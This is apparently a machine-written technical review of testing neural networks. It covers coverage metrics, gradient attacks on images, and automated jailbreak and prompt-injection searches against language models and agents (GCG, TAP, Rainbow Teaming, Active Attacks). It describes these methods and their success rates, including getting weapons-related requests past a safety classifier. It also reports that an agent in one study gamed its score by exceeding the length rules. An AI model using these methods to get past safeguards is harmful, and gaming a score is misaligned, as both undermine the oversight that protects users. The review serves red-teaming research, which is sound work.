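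Counting faults was the difficult part because a network may misclassify 50 images for the same reason, and a tester learns little from the other 49. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore grouped the misclassified images by their VGG-16 features, their true class and the class the network chose, and counted each group as one fault. They found between 85 and 187 faults per network.

To check that the groups were meaningful, they took the ten largest groups for each of two networks and retrained the network on 85% of the images in one group at a time. On average, the retrained networks were right on 67% to 69% of the held-out images in that group, compared with 28% to 30% of the images in other groups.

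The table shows how many of the 30 settings (six combinations times five sizes) had a statistically significant positive correlation with the number of faults.

| Measure | Settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| Multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, based on likelihood | 3 |
| Basic neuron coverage | 2 |
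| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, based on distance | 0 |

Chance alone would produce about one such result in 30, so most of the neuron-based measures did little better than chance. Geometric diversity was also three to five times faster to compute than surprise coverage. Its correlations were consistent but modest, typically around 0.3, so a more diverse test set could easily reveal fewer faults than a less diverse one.

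Circularity is also a risk, because the same VGG-16 features define both the diversity score and the faults. A test set spread widely across those features might include images from more groups of any kind, whether or not the groups reflect real faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for this in two of the six combinations by grouping all the images, including those the network classified correctly. Test sets that covered more of these general groups didn't reveal more faults. This makes the simplest version of the objection less likely, but a fault count that didn't use VGG-16 would be more convincing.

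In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated with the number of misclassified images. Diversity therefore seems to help a tester find more kinds of failure without increasing the total number found. This is useful to a tester who wants a varied list of problems to fix, but a random sample is better for estimating an error rate.

The comparison also used randomly drawn test sets. Random sets of the same size may have almost the same neuron coverage, especially if the measure is near its maximum, which would make any correlation hard to detect. Using random sets also left untested what happens when a search deliberately maximises either measure. Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment partly fills this gap for neuron coverage, but the case for guiding a search by geometric diversity is still extrapolated from correlations measured only on images.

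### Coverage in language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the neuron-based measures on language models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. The largest had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. A language model processes a text token by token, so each neuron produces many outputs per text. Ren and colleagues averaged these outputs, which reduces the computation needed to measure coverage but can hide a neuron's strong response to a single word.

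Their first experiment separated errors from mere novelty, two things that earlier validations had often confused. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions. In the noisy version, small changes such as "Htow" for "How" left the model's answer unchanged. In the adversarial version, equally small changes, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", made the answer wrong. If coverage responds to errors, the adversarial texts should add clearly more coverage than the noisy ones.

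The adversarial texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy texts, according to the paper's summary, or 0.28% according to its detailed results. In BERT-like models, for example, boundary coverage rose by 19.3 percentage points with the noisy texts and 19.8 with the adversarial ones. Nearly all the extra coverage came from the texts being new. Some of the differences between the noisy and adversarial texts were statistically significant, but they are too small to help a tester much.

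Coverage was better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of real texts with sets made from slightly altered copies of a small sample. On classification tasks, coverage ranked these sets correctly in 26 of 33 configurations, and in 30 of 33 it correctly ranked sets by the number of classes they contained. Layer-wise covariance was the least reliable at ranking sets of altered copies, partly because adding texts close to the average can lower the score.

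Aghababaeyan and colleagues found a significant positive correlation between neuron-based coverage and geometric diversity in only 13 of 175 settings. This need not conflict with Ren and colleagues' result, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared random sets of natural images, which probably differed little in diversity, while Ren and colleagues compared thousands of distinct texts with near-copies. Coverage seems able to detect that a test set is very repetitive, but a tester could also learn this by comparing the texts themselves, without running the model.

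Ren and colleagues then used coverage to guide a search. The baseline applied random changes, such as swapping in synonyms, to 1,000 starting texts. The guided version also kept any altered text that increased coverage and altered it again. Each generated 10,000 texts for the classification tasks:

| Guidance | Adversarial texts per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Basic neuron coverage | 1,604 |
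| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Combining the three measures raised the share of adversarial texts from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives the gain as 3.35%, but the counts support 4.56. Basic neuron coverage alone found 15 more adversarial texts than random changes did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

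The combined gain is large enough to be useful, but coverage may not account for all of it. The guided search builds on texts it has already changed, so its later texts can drift further from the originals, and a text with more changes is more likely to confuse a model. A baseline that kept the same number of altered texts at random would show how much of the gain came from coverage. The guided search found about 1.29 times as many adversarial texts per test, so it finds more per hour only if the coverage calculations add less than about 29% to the time per test. Ren and colleagues report about 265 seconds for the combined search on classification tasks but give no time for the baseline.

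*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a more favourable result for the same kind of signal. Activation patterns differed clearly between normal queries and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The two findings are compatible because recognising a known kind of input is a different task from searching for unknown failures.

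A detector learns from labelled examples of jailbreaks and normal queries. It can separate the two using any difference in their activations, even one that comes from prompt style, such as elaborate role-play, and is unrelated to whether the model complies. A search guided by coverage has no labelled examples and rewards any unfamiliar activation, harmless or not. Once one jailbreak has activated a set of neurons, similar jailbreaks earn no further reward, whereas a detector would keep flagging them.

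## Searching for attacks: gradients or text

Neuron coverage guides a search towards anything new. A tester with white-box access can instead choose a particular failure and follow the gradient towards it. For images, this is usually the best way to find attacks. For text, a second language model that rewrites prompts in ordinary words often works better, though gradient methods improved a good deal in 2026.

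### Following the gradient in an image

The tester limits how far each pixel in an adversarial image may differ from its original value, to keep the changes invisible. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255, or about 0.031.

The standard search within that limit is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

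x_(t+1) = Π[x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t))]

Here x_t is the picture after t steps, and L is a loss that rises as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct class. The sign of the gradient shows whether to brighten or darken each pixel, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel past the limit back to the nearest allowed value. With α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 might go to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and then stop at 0.531.

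One gradient calculation gives the direction in which to change every pixel. A 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 values, so a tester who could only change one value at a time and watch the output would need about 3,072 runs to get the same information. The directions are also reliable, because a gradient predicts the effect of small changes well and pixels can change by small amounts.

Mądry and colleagues found that the model's loss rose steadily during a PGD search and levelled off after a few steps. To check how much the starting point mattered, they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at very different altered pictures but with nearly the same loss, so a tester doesn't need a particular starting point. The team conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

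### When gradients mislead

A defence can make gradients useless without removing the weakness, for example by making the classifier extremely confident. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the correct class leads by 5 points in the classifier's raw scores, 1 − p is about 0.007, which is small but usable. Multiplying all the scores by 10 makes the lead 50 points and 1 − p about 2 × 10⁻²², which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though the classifier makes the same decision on every picture as before.

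*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published defence for which nearly every entry in the gradient was zero and PGD barely worked. Dividing the scores by a constant made the attack much more effective.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can hide its gradients, and a way around each:

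- The defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The tester runs the real step forwards but uses a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient.
- The defence alters the input at random, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. The tester averages over many runs.
- The defence passes the input through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The tester rewrites the problem in terms of other variables that avoid the chain.

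"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on hiding their gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Their work also describes signs that a model's gradients are misleading. A white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can, so a white-box attack ought to be at least as strong. If a black-box attack beats it, the gradients are probably misleading. They may also be misleading if random sampling finds adversarial pictures that PGD missed, or if PGD still fails on some pictures with no limit on the changes. The absence of these signs proves little, because they don't identify every case of hidden gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

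Croce and Hein therefore built *AutoAttack*, which combines three gradient-based attacks with Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's output scores. Two of the gradient attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and the other with a loss that doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The table gives the percentage of pictures that three defended networks still classified correctly after each attack. The last column counts a picture as correct only if all four attacks failed on it.

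| Network | No attack | PGD, usual loss | PGD, scale-free loss | Random search | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Pang and colleagues (2020) | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On the first network, gradient attacks beat random search, as expected. The second was vulnerable to random search, though PGD with the usual loss almost always failed against it. PGD with a better loss reduced its accuracy to zero. On the third, random search beat every gradient attack.

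In their main test of 49 networks, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13. The diagnostic rule works best for large gaps. Random search also came first or tied on all nine networks for handwritten digits, but it led by only two points on the one by Mądry and colleagues. A gap that small might just mean that the gradient attacks needed more steps.

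### How a gradient ranks token swaps

A pixel can become 1% brighter, but a prompt can't contain 1% more of a word. *Greedy coordinate gradient* search (GCG), which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced, uses gradients despite this. The tester chooses a target text, usually the opening words of a reply that agrees to a forbidden request. GCG then looks for a short string of extra tokens that makes the target text likely. Its loss is

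L = −Σ log P(tᵢ | prompt, extra tokens, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

where tᵢ is the i-th token of the target. The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the whole text.

GCG chooses each change by calculating the gradient of L at each extra token's embedding and using it to estimate how much each possible swap would change the loss. Wu and colleagues' search for glitch tokens estimates entropy in the same way. With 20 extra tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are a million possible swaps, and a single gradient calculation ranks them all. GCG draws a few hundred candidates at random from the most promising swaps, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. A typical run repeats this for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, for a total of 256,000 candidates tested.

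The weak point of gradient-guided search is its assumption, stated in *ADAPT* (2026), that a gradient can predict the effect of replacing a whole token. The prediction can be wrong because replacing a token is a much larger change than the small ones a gradient describes. According to *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), these errors cause the search to fail against heavily defended models. Its method instead takes candidates from a text-generating diffusion model, which also keeps the attack readable.

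*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) points out that the gradient only builds the list of candidates, and the attack then chooses among them by their actual loss. A poor estimate of the gradient therefore does limited damage. This also lets testers measure what the gradient contributes by filling the list at random and leaving everything else unchanged.

### Tree search with an attacker model

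A tester can avoid the problem of token swaps by having another language model write the attacks. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, use two helper models, an attacker and a judge. Their method, TAP, repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes several variations of each current prompt, with the earlier attempts and their results in view.
2. The judge removes the variations that seem unlikely to work.
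3. The target model answers the rest, and the judge scores its replies.
4. If none has succeeded, the highest-scoring prompts become the starting points for the next round.

TAP is a black-box method guided by an output signal, the judge's score. When the attacker wrote only one variation at a time, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without the judge's filtering, success stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. Trying several variations at once therefore increased success more than filtering did, while filtering mostly reduced the number of queries.

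TAP needed about 29 queries per request against GPT-4, compared with the 256,000 tests in a typical GCG run. Each GCG test takes less computation, because the model only scores a fixed text instead of writing a reply. Even so, the gap shows how much the attacker model contributes, since it can draw on kinds of wording that tend to persuade, whereas GCG starts from arbitrary tokens.

### A direct comparison on AI agents

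*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares GCG and TAP on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions.

They used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents handle office files and email (the Workspace suite), bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. In each of the four suites, they paired each of five ordinary user tasks with each of four malicious goals, for 80 pairs in total. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the malicious action, such as sending an email, so the final results didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

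GCG adjusted 30 tokens around a plain statement of the malicious goal for 800 steps, with 256 candidates per step. TAP used GPT-5 as the attacker and GPT-5-mini as the judge, and its settings allowed roughly 100 candidates per search. Each method had one version that tailored an attack to a single task pair and another that looked for a universal attack, using 18 training pairs. Hofer and colleagues ran every search four times and tested each result six times. On Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, they got these results:

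| Search | Success rate | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, single task | 44.6% | 0.6 |
| GCG, single task | 23.0% | 1.5 |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 2.4 |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | 21.9 |

TAP succeeded nearly twice as often and took less time, although the hours exclude the computation that GPT-5 used on OpenAI's machines. Universal GCG was slow because each step went through all 18 training pairs.

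The exception was Workspace, where universal GCG matched or outperformed TAP. Hofer and colleagues suggest that those tasks offered fewer opportunities for persuasive wording. With only 20 task pairs in each suite, the result could also be due to chance.

A good part of TAP's lead came from the attacker model. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker, single-task success fell to 36.6% and universal success to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's 24.1%. Text search with a weak attacker can therefore be worse than gradient search. TAP's judge was also unreliable. On Qwen3-4B, it flagged every attack that worked, but only about half of the attacks it flagged had worked. TAP won despite this noisy guidance signal, and a better judge might increase its lead.

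GPT-5 was much harder to attack. TAP succeeded in under 5% of trials, though its universal version worked at least once on 30% of the task pairs. Attacks that gave orders or claimed authority worked well on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. The attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 presented the malicious action as an ordinary part of the user's task. A search that reads the target's replies can change strategy in this way, but GCG is unlikely to because it changes one token at a time.

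The comparison has important limits. Hofer and colleagues couldn't run TAP on Gemma3-4B, their other open model, for lack of compatible software, so the direct comparison depends on one small model. They also couldn't run GCG on GPT-5, because its weights are private. They fixed the number of steps in advance and used a gradient method from 2023.

A smaller comparison had a similar result but was a less fair test of gradient-based search. In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers (2026) gave three methods 500 iterations for each of 18 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. AttnGCG, a variant of GCG, succeeded on one request. GPTFuzzer, which rewrites a collection of jailbreak templates, succeeded on 15, and PAPILLON, which generates its own, succeeded on 4. GPTFuzzer was also the fastest, at about three hours, compared with nearly six for PAPILLON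 and six and a half for AttnGCG.

GPTFuzzer started with 25 human-written templates, while PAPILLON started with none. Since both work in text without gradients, the templates probably explain much of the difference between 15 and 4. The scoring also favoured the text methods. AttnGCG's final string was tried once on each request, but a request counted as a success for GPTFuzzer if any of its many templates worked.

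### Random swaps in place of ranked ones

TAP and GCG differ in much more than their use of gradients, so comparing them can't show what gradients contribute. To test this, Hofer and colleagues reran GCG with random token swaps instead of gradient-ranked ones and kept everything else the same. On the Slack and Workspace suites, the random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the gradient version about 25%. The random version also succeeded at least once on about 67% of task pairs, compared with about 50% for the gradient version.

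*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports a similar result on Llama 2 7B. With equal computation, random swaps succeeded on 42% (±4 points) of harmful requests and GCG on 45% (±5 points). Under the diagnostic rule for images, such results would suggest that someone had hidden the gradients. A simpler explanation here is that gradients predict the effect of a token swap poorly even in an undefended model.

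A search without gradients isn't necessarily black-box. Nurlanov and colleagues' method needs the model's output probabilities to calculate the loss. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for this kind of text search, lists the access each method requires and notes that some gradient-free searches need these probabilities too.

The best evidence that gradients help comes from *Claudini* (2026), which compares 33 published methods at equal computation. The task is to make a model output ten randomly chosen tokens exactly. Averaged over five models, the gradient-based method GCG reached a loss of 4.43, where zero would be perfect. The best method without gradients reached 10.51, and Nurlanov and colleagues' random search reached 13.01. Some gradient methods did worse than both of these, but all the leading methods used gradients.

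The difference between the two tasks may explain the conflict. Models have no tendency to output ten random tokens, so the search has to make many precise improvements, and the loss in that task measures exactly what the tester wants. Attacks on safety-trained models usually target a few ordinary words of agreement, which are much easier to produce. The model can also begin by agreeing and then refuse, so a low loss doesn't guarantee success. Gradients may therefore be good at lowering the loss but not help much when lowering it further no longer makes the attack more likely to succeed.

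In *TACS*, Xiao (2026) observed that the loss in GCG runs on Llama 3 8B kept falling after about step 350, but the success rate hardly rose.

### Better gradient searches in 2026

TACS keeps GCG's gradient-ranked proposals but changes how the search chooses among them. GCG always picks the candidate with the lowest current loss. TACS also considers how well each candidate produces the first words of the target text, and uses gradients to estimate how much later steps could improve it. With 500 steps on Llama 3 8B, TACS raised the success rate from 20.5% to 96.0%. On Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 30.8% to 77.8%.

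Nurlanov and colleagues also made their largest gain by changing which candidates they kept. They saved every candidate from the random search, picked 100 that included both those with the lowest loss and some from different stages, and tested whether these produced harmful replies. The success rate rose from 42% to about 80%. In both cases, the search was already generating good candidates but discarding them. TACS's selection rule also uses gradients, so an internal signal may be more useful for choosing between candidates than for proposing them. Combining the rule with random proposals would have tested this, but Xiao didn't try it.

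*Claudini* takes another approach and has AI agents design the search algorithms. In its main experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 receives the published methods, their results and a scoring program. It then writes a new algorithm, tests it and tries to improve on it, over about 100 rounds. The best algorithms from this process were stronger than any of the published ones:

- GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 test requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past it, compared with 48% for the best existing method.
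- Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model that its developers trained to resist prompt injection. The new algorithm made it output a chosen word in 100% of tests, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. The agent had developed the algorithm on smaller, unrelated models.

Most of the progress came from combining known techniques and adjusting their settings. The agent's search also shows the danger of following a signal too closely. In one run, after it ran out of real improvements, it lowered its score by using longer attack strings than the rules allowed and by searching for random starts that happened to score well. These tricks didn't help on new requests.

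The best gradient search of 2026 could therefore probably beat Hofer and colleagues' 24%. In *Claudini*, tuning GCG's settings alone lowered its average loss from 4.43 to 3.26. Text search could also improve, since its success depends strongly on the attacker model. A tester with white-box access has good reason to run both, and to include a version of the gradient search with random swaps to check that the gradients are helping.

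### Transferring an attack to another model

Hofer and colleagues also tested GCG attacks computed on Qwen3-4B against seven other models, using 20 task pairs on which GCG had already succeeded. The table gives the success rates.

| Model | Single-task attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (original target) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
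| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The attacks kept much of their strength on models from the same family that were nearly 60 times larger, but almost none on most models from other developers. Whether an attack transfers therefore seems to depend more on a model's training and design than on its size.

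Optimising an attack on several models at once can help it transfer to others. With gradients, this usually requires models that split text into the same tokens, because the gradient ranks token swaps within a single vocabulary. Random search doesn't have this restriction, since each model can split the candidate text in its own way. When Nurlanov and colleagues added Llama 3, which uses different tokens, to their source models, success on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12% to 22%. They also found that attack strings of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than strings of 40 to 60, although the longer ones worked better on the original model.

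Attacks that work well on one model don't necessarily transfer to others. TACS attacks succeeded 96% of the time on Llama 3 8B but only 10.5% of the time on GPT-4. A failed transfer is also poor evidence that a model is safe. GCG attacks developed on Qwen3-4B hardly ever worked on GPT-5, but TAP, which could query GPT-5 directly, found at least one working attack for nearly a third of the task pairs.

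### People against automated attacks

Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. They generally recommend methods that work directly in text. However, a gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against one of the twelve defences they broke, close to the 98% they got with reinforcement learning. They held a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, their automated text search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants between them succeeded every time.

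For images, by contrast, Nasr and colleagues note that algorithms such as PGD, which need little compute, broke defences far more effectively than any person could. People have a lifetime of practice at persuading others with words, but little intuition for how to change 3,072 pixel values. The 100% figure combines the results of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that one typical tester would beat the search. The competition also took place before the improved gradient searches of 2026.

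## Rewarding novelty and diversity in test prompts

TAP and GCG search for a way to get one forbidden reply. A tester who wants to know the range of a model's failures needs many different attacks, but a search that rewards only success tends to find the same few repeatedly. The usual remedies also reward variety, and none of them uses the target's internal signals.

### Why success-only search collapses

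Suppose an attacker model can write two kinds of prompt, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 80% of the time. If it writes equal numbers of each, it succeeds 85% of the time. It can raise that average only by writing more of the better kind, so training pushes it to write nothing else. The other kind disappears from the results, although it exposes a weakness that is nearly as bad.

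Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, describe this happening to an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Once the attacker finds a few prompts that work, training reinforces them, and the reward doesn't favour untried prompts. With a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, its prompts varied a little more, but still much less than with a reward for novelty. An attacker without a record of its earlier prompts can repeat them, however random it is.

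### One best prompt per cell

*Quality-diversity search* prevents collapse by making each prompt compete only with prompts of the same kind. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied it to language models with a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, by ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt so far for that combination. The search repeats these steps:

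1. It picks a prompt from the grid at random and a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the destination's risk category, then its style.
3. If the result is too similar to the original prompt, the search discards it.
4. The target answers, and a judge compares this reply with the reply to the destination's current prompt. The prompt that got the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

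Take a grid of two risks by three styles, with scores from 0 to 1 for how harmful each reply is. (The judge in Rainbow Teaming compares replies directly, but scores make the example easier to follow.)

| | Role play | Misspellings | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.9 | 0.3 | empty |
| Cybercrime | 0.4 | empty | 0.2 |

Four of the six cells are full, so coverage is 67%. The scores add up to 1.8, which is called the QD-score. The search rewrites the fraud role play as a misspelled cybercrime request, which scores 0.5 and fills an empty cell. It then rewrites that prompt as a misspelled fraud request, which scores 0.7 and replaces the prompt that scored 0.3. A new cybercrime role play scores 0.35, so the search discards it and keeps the one that scored 0.4. Coverage is now 83% and the QD-score is 2.7. A search that kept only its best prompt would have discarded all three new prompts, since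 none beats the existing best score of 0.9.

The search moves prompts between cells because an attack that works for one risk often needs only small changes to work for another, as in this example. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that rewrote prompts only within their own cell, and both did worse.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 prompts worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% on two less guarded models. These rates depend on a reliable judge. When Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the comparisons with a safety classifier's score, the search soon reached the maximum score, but GPT-4 rated fewer of the attacks as successful.

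Later methods changed what each cell stores or how it is filled. *RainbowPlus* (2025) argues that allowing only one prompt per cell restricts variety. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) train four attacker models and assign each a share of the styles. They ask an attacker for a prompt that fits a particular cell, then calculate its reward by multiplying three probabilities: that the reply is unsafe, that it falls in the requested risk category and that the prompt has the requested style. An attacker therefore gets little reward for repeating a successful attack of the wrong category or style. For example, an attack with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 gets a reward of 0.36.

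### Adding novelty to the reward

Hong and colleagues use no grid. They keep every prompt the attacker has written and pay it for writing something unlike them. For a prompt x and the target's reply y, the reward is

R(y) − β · D − λ_E · log π(x) + λ₁ · B₁(x) + λ₂ · B₂(x)

R(y) is a classifier's toxicity score for the reply. D measures how far the attacker has drifted from an ordinary language model, and subtracting it discourages gibberish. The term with log π(x), where π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, rewards randomness. B₁ and B₂ reward novelty: B₁ falls as the prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, and B₂ falls as the prompt gets closer to them in meaning, as measured by sentence embeddings.

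Changing the weights can change which prompt gets the highest reward. Suppose the reward has only R and one weighted novelty term, equal to minus the average similarity to earlier prompts. A familiar attack has a toxicity score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9, and a new one has 0.7 and 0.2. With a novelty weight of 0.1, the familiar attack scores higher, 0.81 to 0.68. With a weight of 0.5, the new one scores higher, 0.60 to 0.45. With a weight of 4, the familiar attack scores −2.7 and the new one −0.1, so both score below a harmless prompt with no similarity to earlier prompts, which scores 0. Hong and colleagues used the same weights in all their experiments but acknowledge that other models or tasks may need different ones.

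On a text-completion task, the attacker trained with novelty terms succeeded about as often as one trained without them, and its prompts were much more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also succeeded more often. Rewarding prompts for getting varied replies, rather than for being novel, did less to vary the prompts.

They also found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B, which had a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. The printed examples make this result less impressive. In one, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, the model told the user that becoming a doctor was unrealistic because the user was a language model. In another, rated 85%, it said that children can't support their parents. These replies are confused, but few people would call them hateful, so the novelty terms may have led the attacker to find the classifier's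 mistakes as well as the target's.

### Changing the target during the search

A novelty reward weakens the incentive to repeat old attacks but doesn't remove it, because those attacks still work. A tester can remove it by training the target to refuse them. Samvelyan and colleagues did this once, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 1,200 of their attacks. The success rate of 300 held-out attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the fine-tuned model still achieved a 39% success rate. The held-out attacks came from the same kind of search against the old model, so they didn't cover weaknesses that a search against the fine-tuned model could find.

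*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) makes such fine-tuning part of the search. An attacker model writes prompts, the target answers, and a safety classifier's score is the attacker's reward. The search saves the prompts that work. At regular intervals, it generates a refusal for each saved prompt, fine-tunes the target to give those refusals, and resets the attacker to its untrained state. The old attacks no longer earn a reward, so the reset attacker has to find others. The variety of attacks stopped increasing after about five rounds.

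Yun and colleagues mainly compared Active Attacks with GFlowNet training, which aims to sample prompts in proportion to their reward instead of settling on the best. GFlowNet training had still collapsed in places, for instance into variations on finding out where someone lives. They gave both methods the same number of scored attempts, fine-tuned a target on each method's attacks, and tried the other method's attacks on it. The target trained on GFlowNet's attacks let through 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts, while the target trained on Active Attacks prompts let through 0.07% of GFlowNet's. Yun and colleagues report the ratio of these figures as a gain of more than 400 times, but it is so large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero. The 31.28% figure is more informative because it means that training on GFlowNet's attacks left many weaknesses open.

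After training on Active Attacks prompts, four small target models resisted an average of 99.7% of attacks from all the methods tested. They resisted 91.0% after training on GFlowNet's prompts, 82.9% after training on prompts from a novelty reward like Hong and colleagues', and 39.6% with no extra training. The test attacks included some from Active Attacks itself, which favours that method. Llama 3.3 70B also resisted 99.3% of attacks after training on prompts that Active Attacks had found against a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 70.5% after training on GFlowNet's prompts.

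The repeated fine-tuning added only about 6% to the running time. It changes the target's weights but doesn't read anything from them, so the target's outputs still guide the search. But the tester must be able to train the target, which black-box access doesn't allow. The later attacks also come from an altered copy, so a tester should rerun them on the original model before reporting them as its failures. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains an attacker through self-play on a much larger scale, supports this caution, since attacks from an early training run didn't always work on other defenders.

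### Learned against random combinations

People have written thousands of jailbreaks, so a tester can get variety by recombining them. An earlier method, WildTeaming, picks a harmful request and some tactics at random from a large collection and asks an attacker model to combine them. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from the US bank Capital One, describes a method that uses the same collection and attacker but learns which combinations to try. Because the collection and attacker are the same, the two methods allow an unusually clean comparison of a generic heuristic, random selection, with an output signal.

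The collection has 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics, which combine into about 670 million pairs. For each trial, the method draws 500 pairs at random. A network with only 2,201 weights uses embeddings of the two texts to predict how likely each pair is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. The method then draws a score for each pair from a bell curve with that mean and spread, and tries the pair with the highest score. A pair with a predicted success of 0.3 and a spread of 0.2 outscores one with 0.4 and 0.05 about three times in ten, so the method sometimes tries uncertain pairs over ones with higher predicted success. After each trial, the network learns from the safety classifier's verdict.

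Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per setting on each of three models. On Llama 3 70B, they got these results:

| How the method chose pairs | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Learned, favouring exploration | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Learned, favouring known successes | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

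The setting that favoured known successes had five times as many successes as random choice but only about 1.2 times as many different requests, because it used each successful request about four times. The exploratory setting found the most different requests, and its attacks were no more alike than the random ones. The other two models showed the same pattern. A tester who compared only success rates would choose the setting that favoured known successes, even though the exploratory one covers more of the collection.

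Part of what the network learned applied to more than one model. After training against Mistral 7B, the network succeeded on 25.4% of trials on Llama 3 70B without retraining, using the setting that favoured known successes. The success rate was 8.8% with random choice and 45.0% with training on Llama itself. Nearly half the improvement over random choice therefore didn't depend on feedback from Llama.

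All these figures rely on one safety classifier. The method also can't use tactics missing from the collection, whereas an attacker that works by trial and error might invent new ones.

### What counts as different

Every method here requires someone to choose a definition of "different". A search can be very thorough within that definition and still miss everything it leaves out. Geometric diversity had the same problem because it depends on what VGG-16 can distinguish.

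A grid's axes define what counts as diverse, and Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are fixed in advance. If a model fails only in long conversations, a grid of risks and styles for single prompts has no cell for that failure. Filling every cell doesn't guarantee variety either. Removing the filter that discards prompts too similar to their parents raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised an overlap score for the prompts' wording from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search was reusing much the same prompts under different labels.

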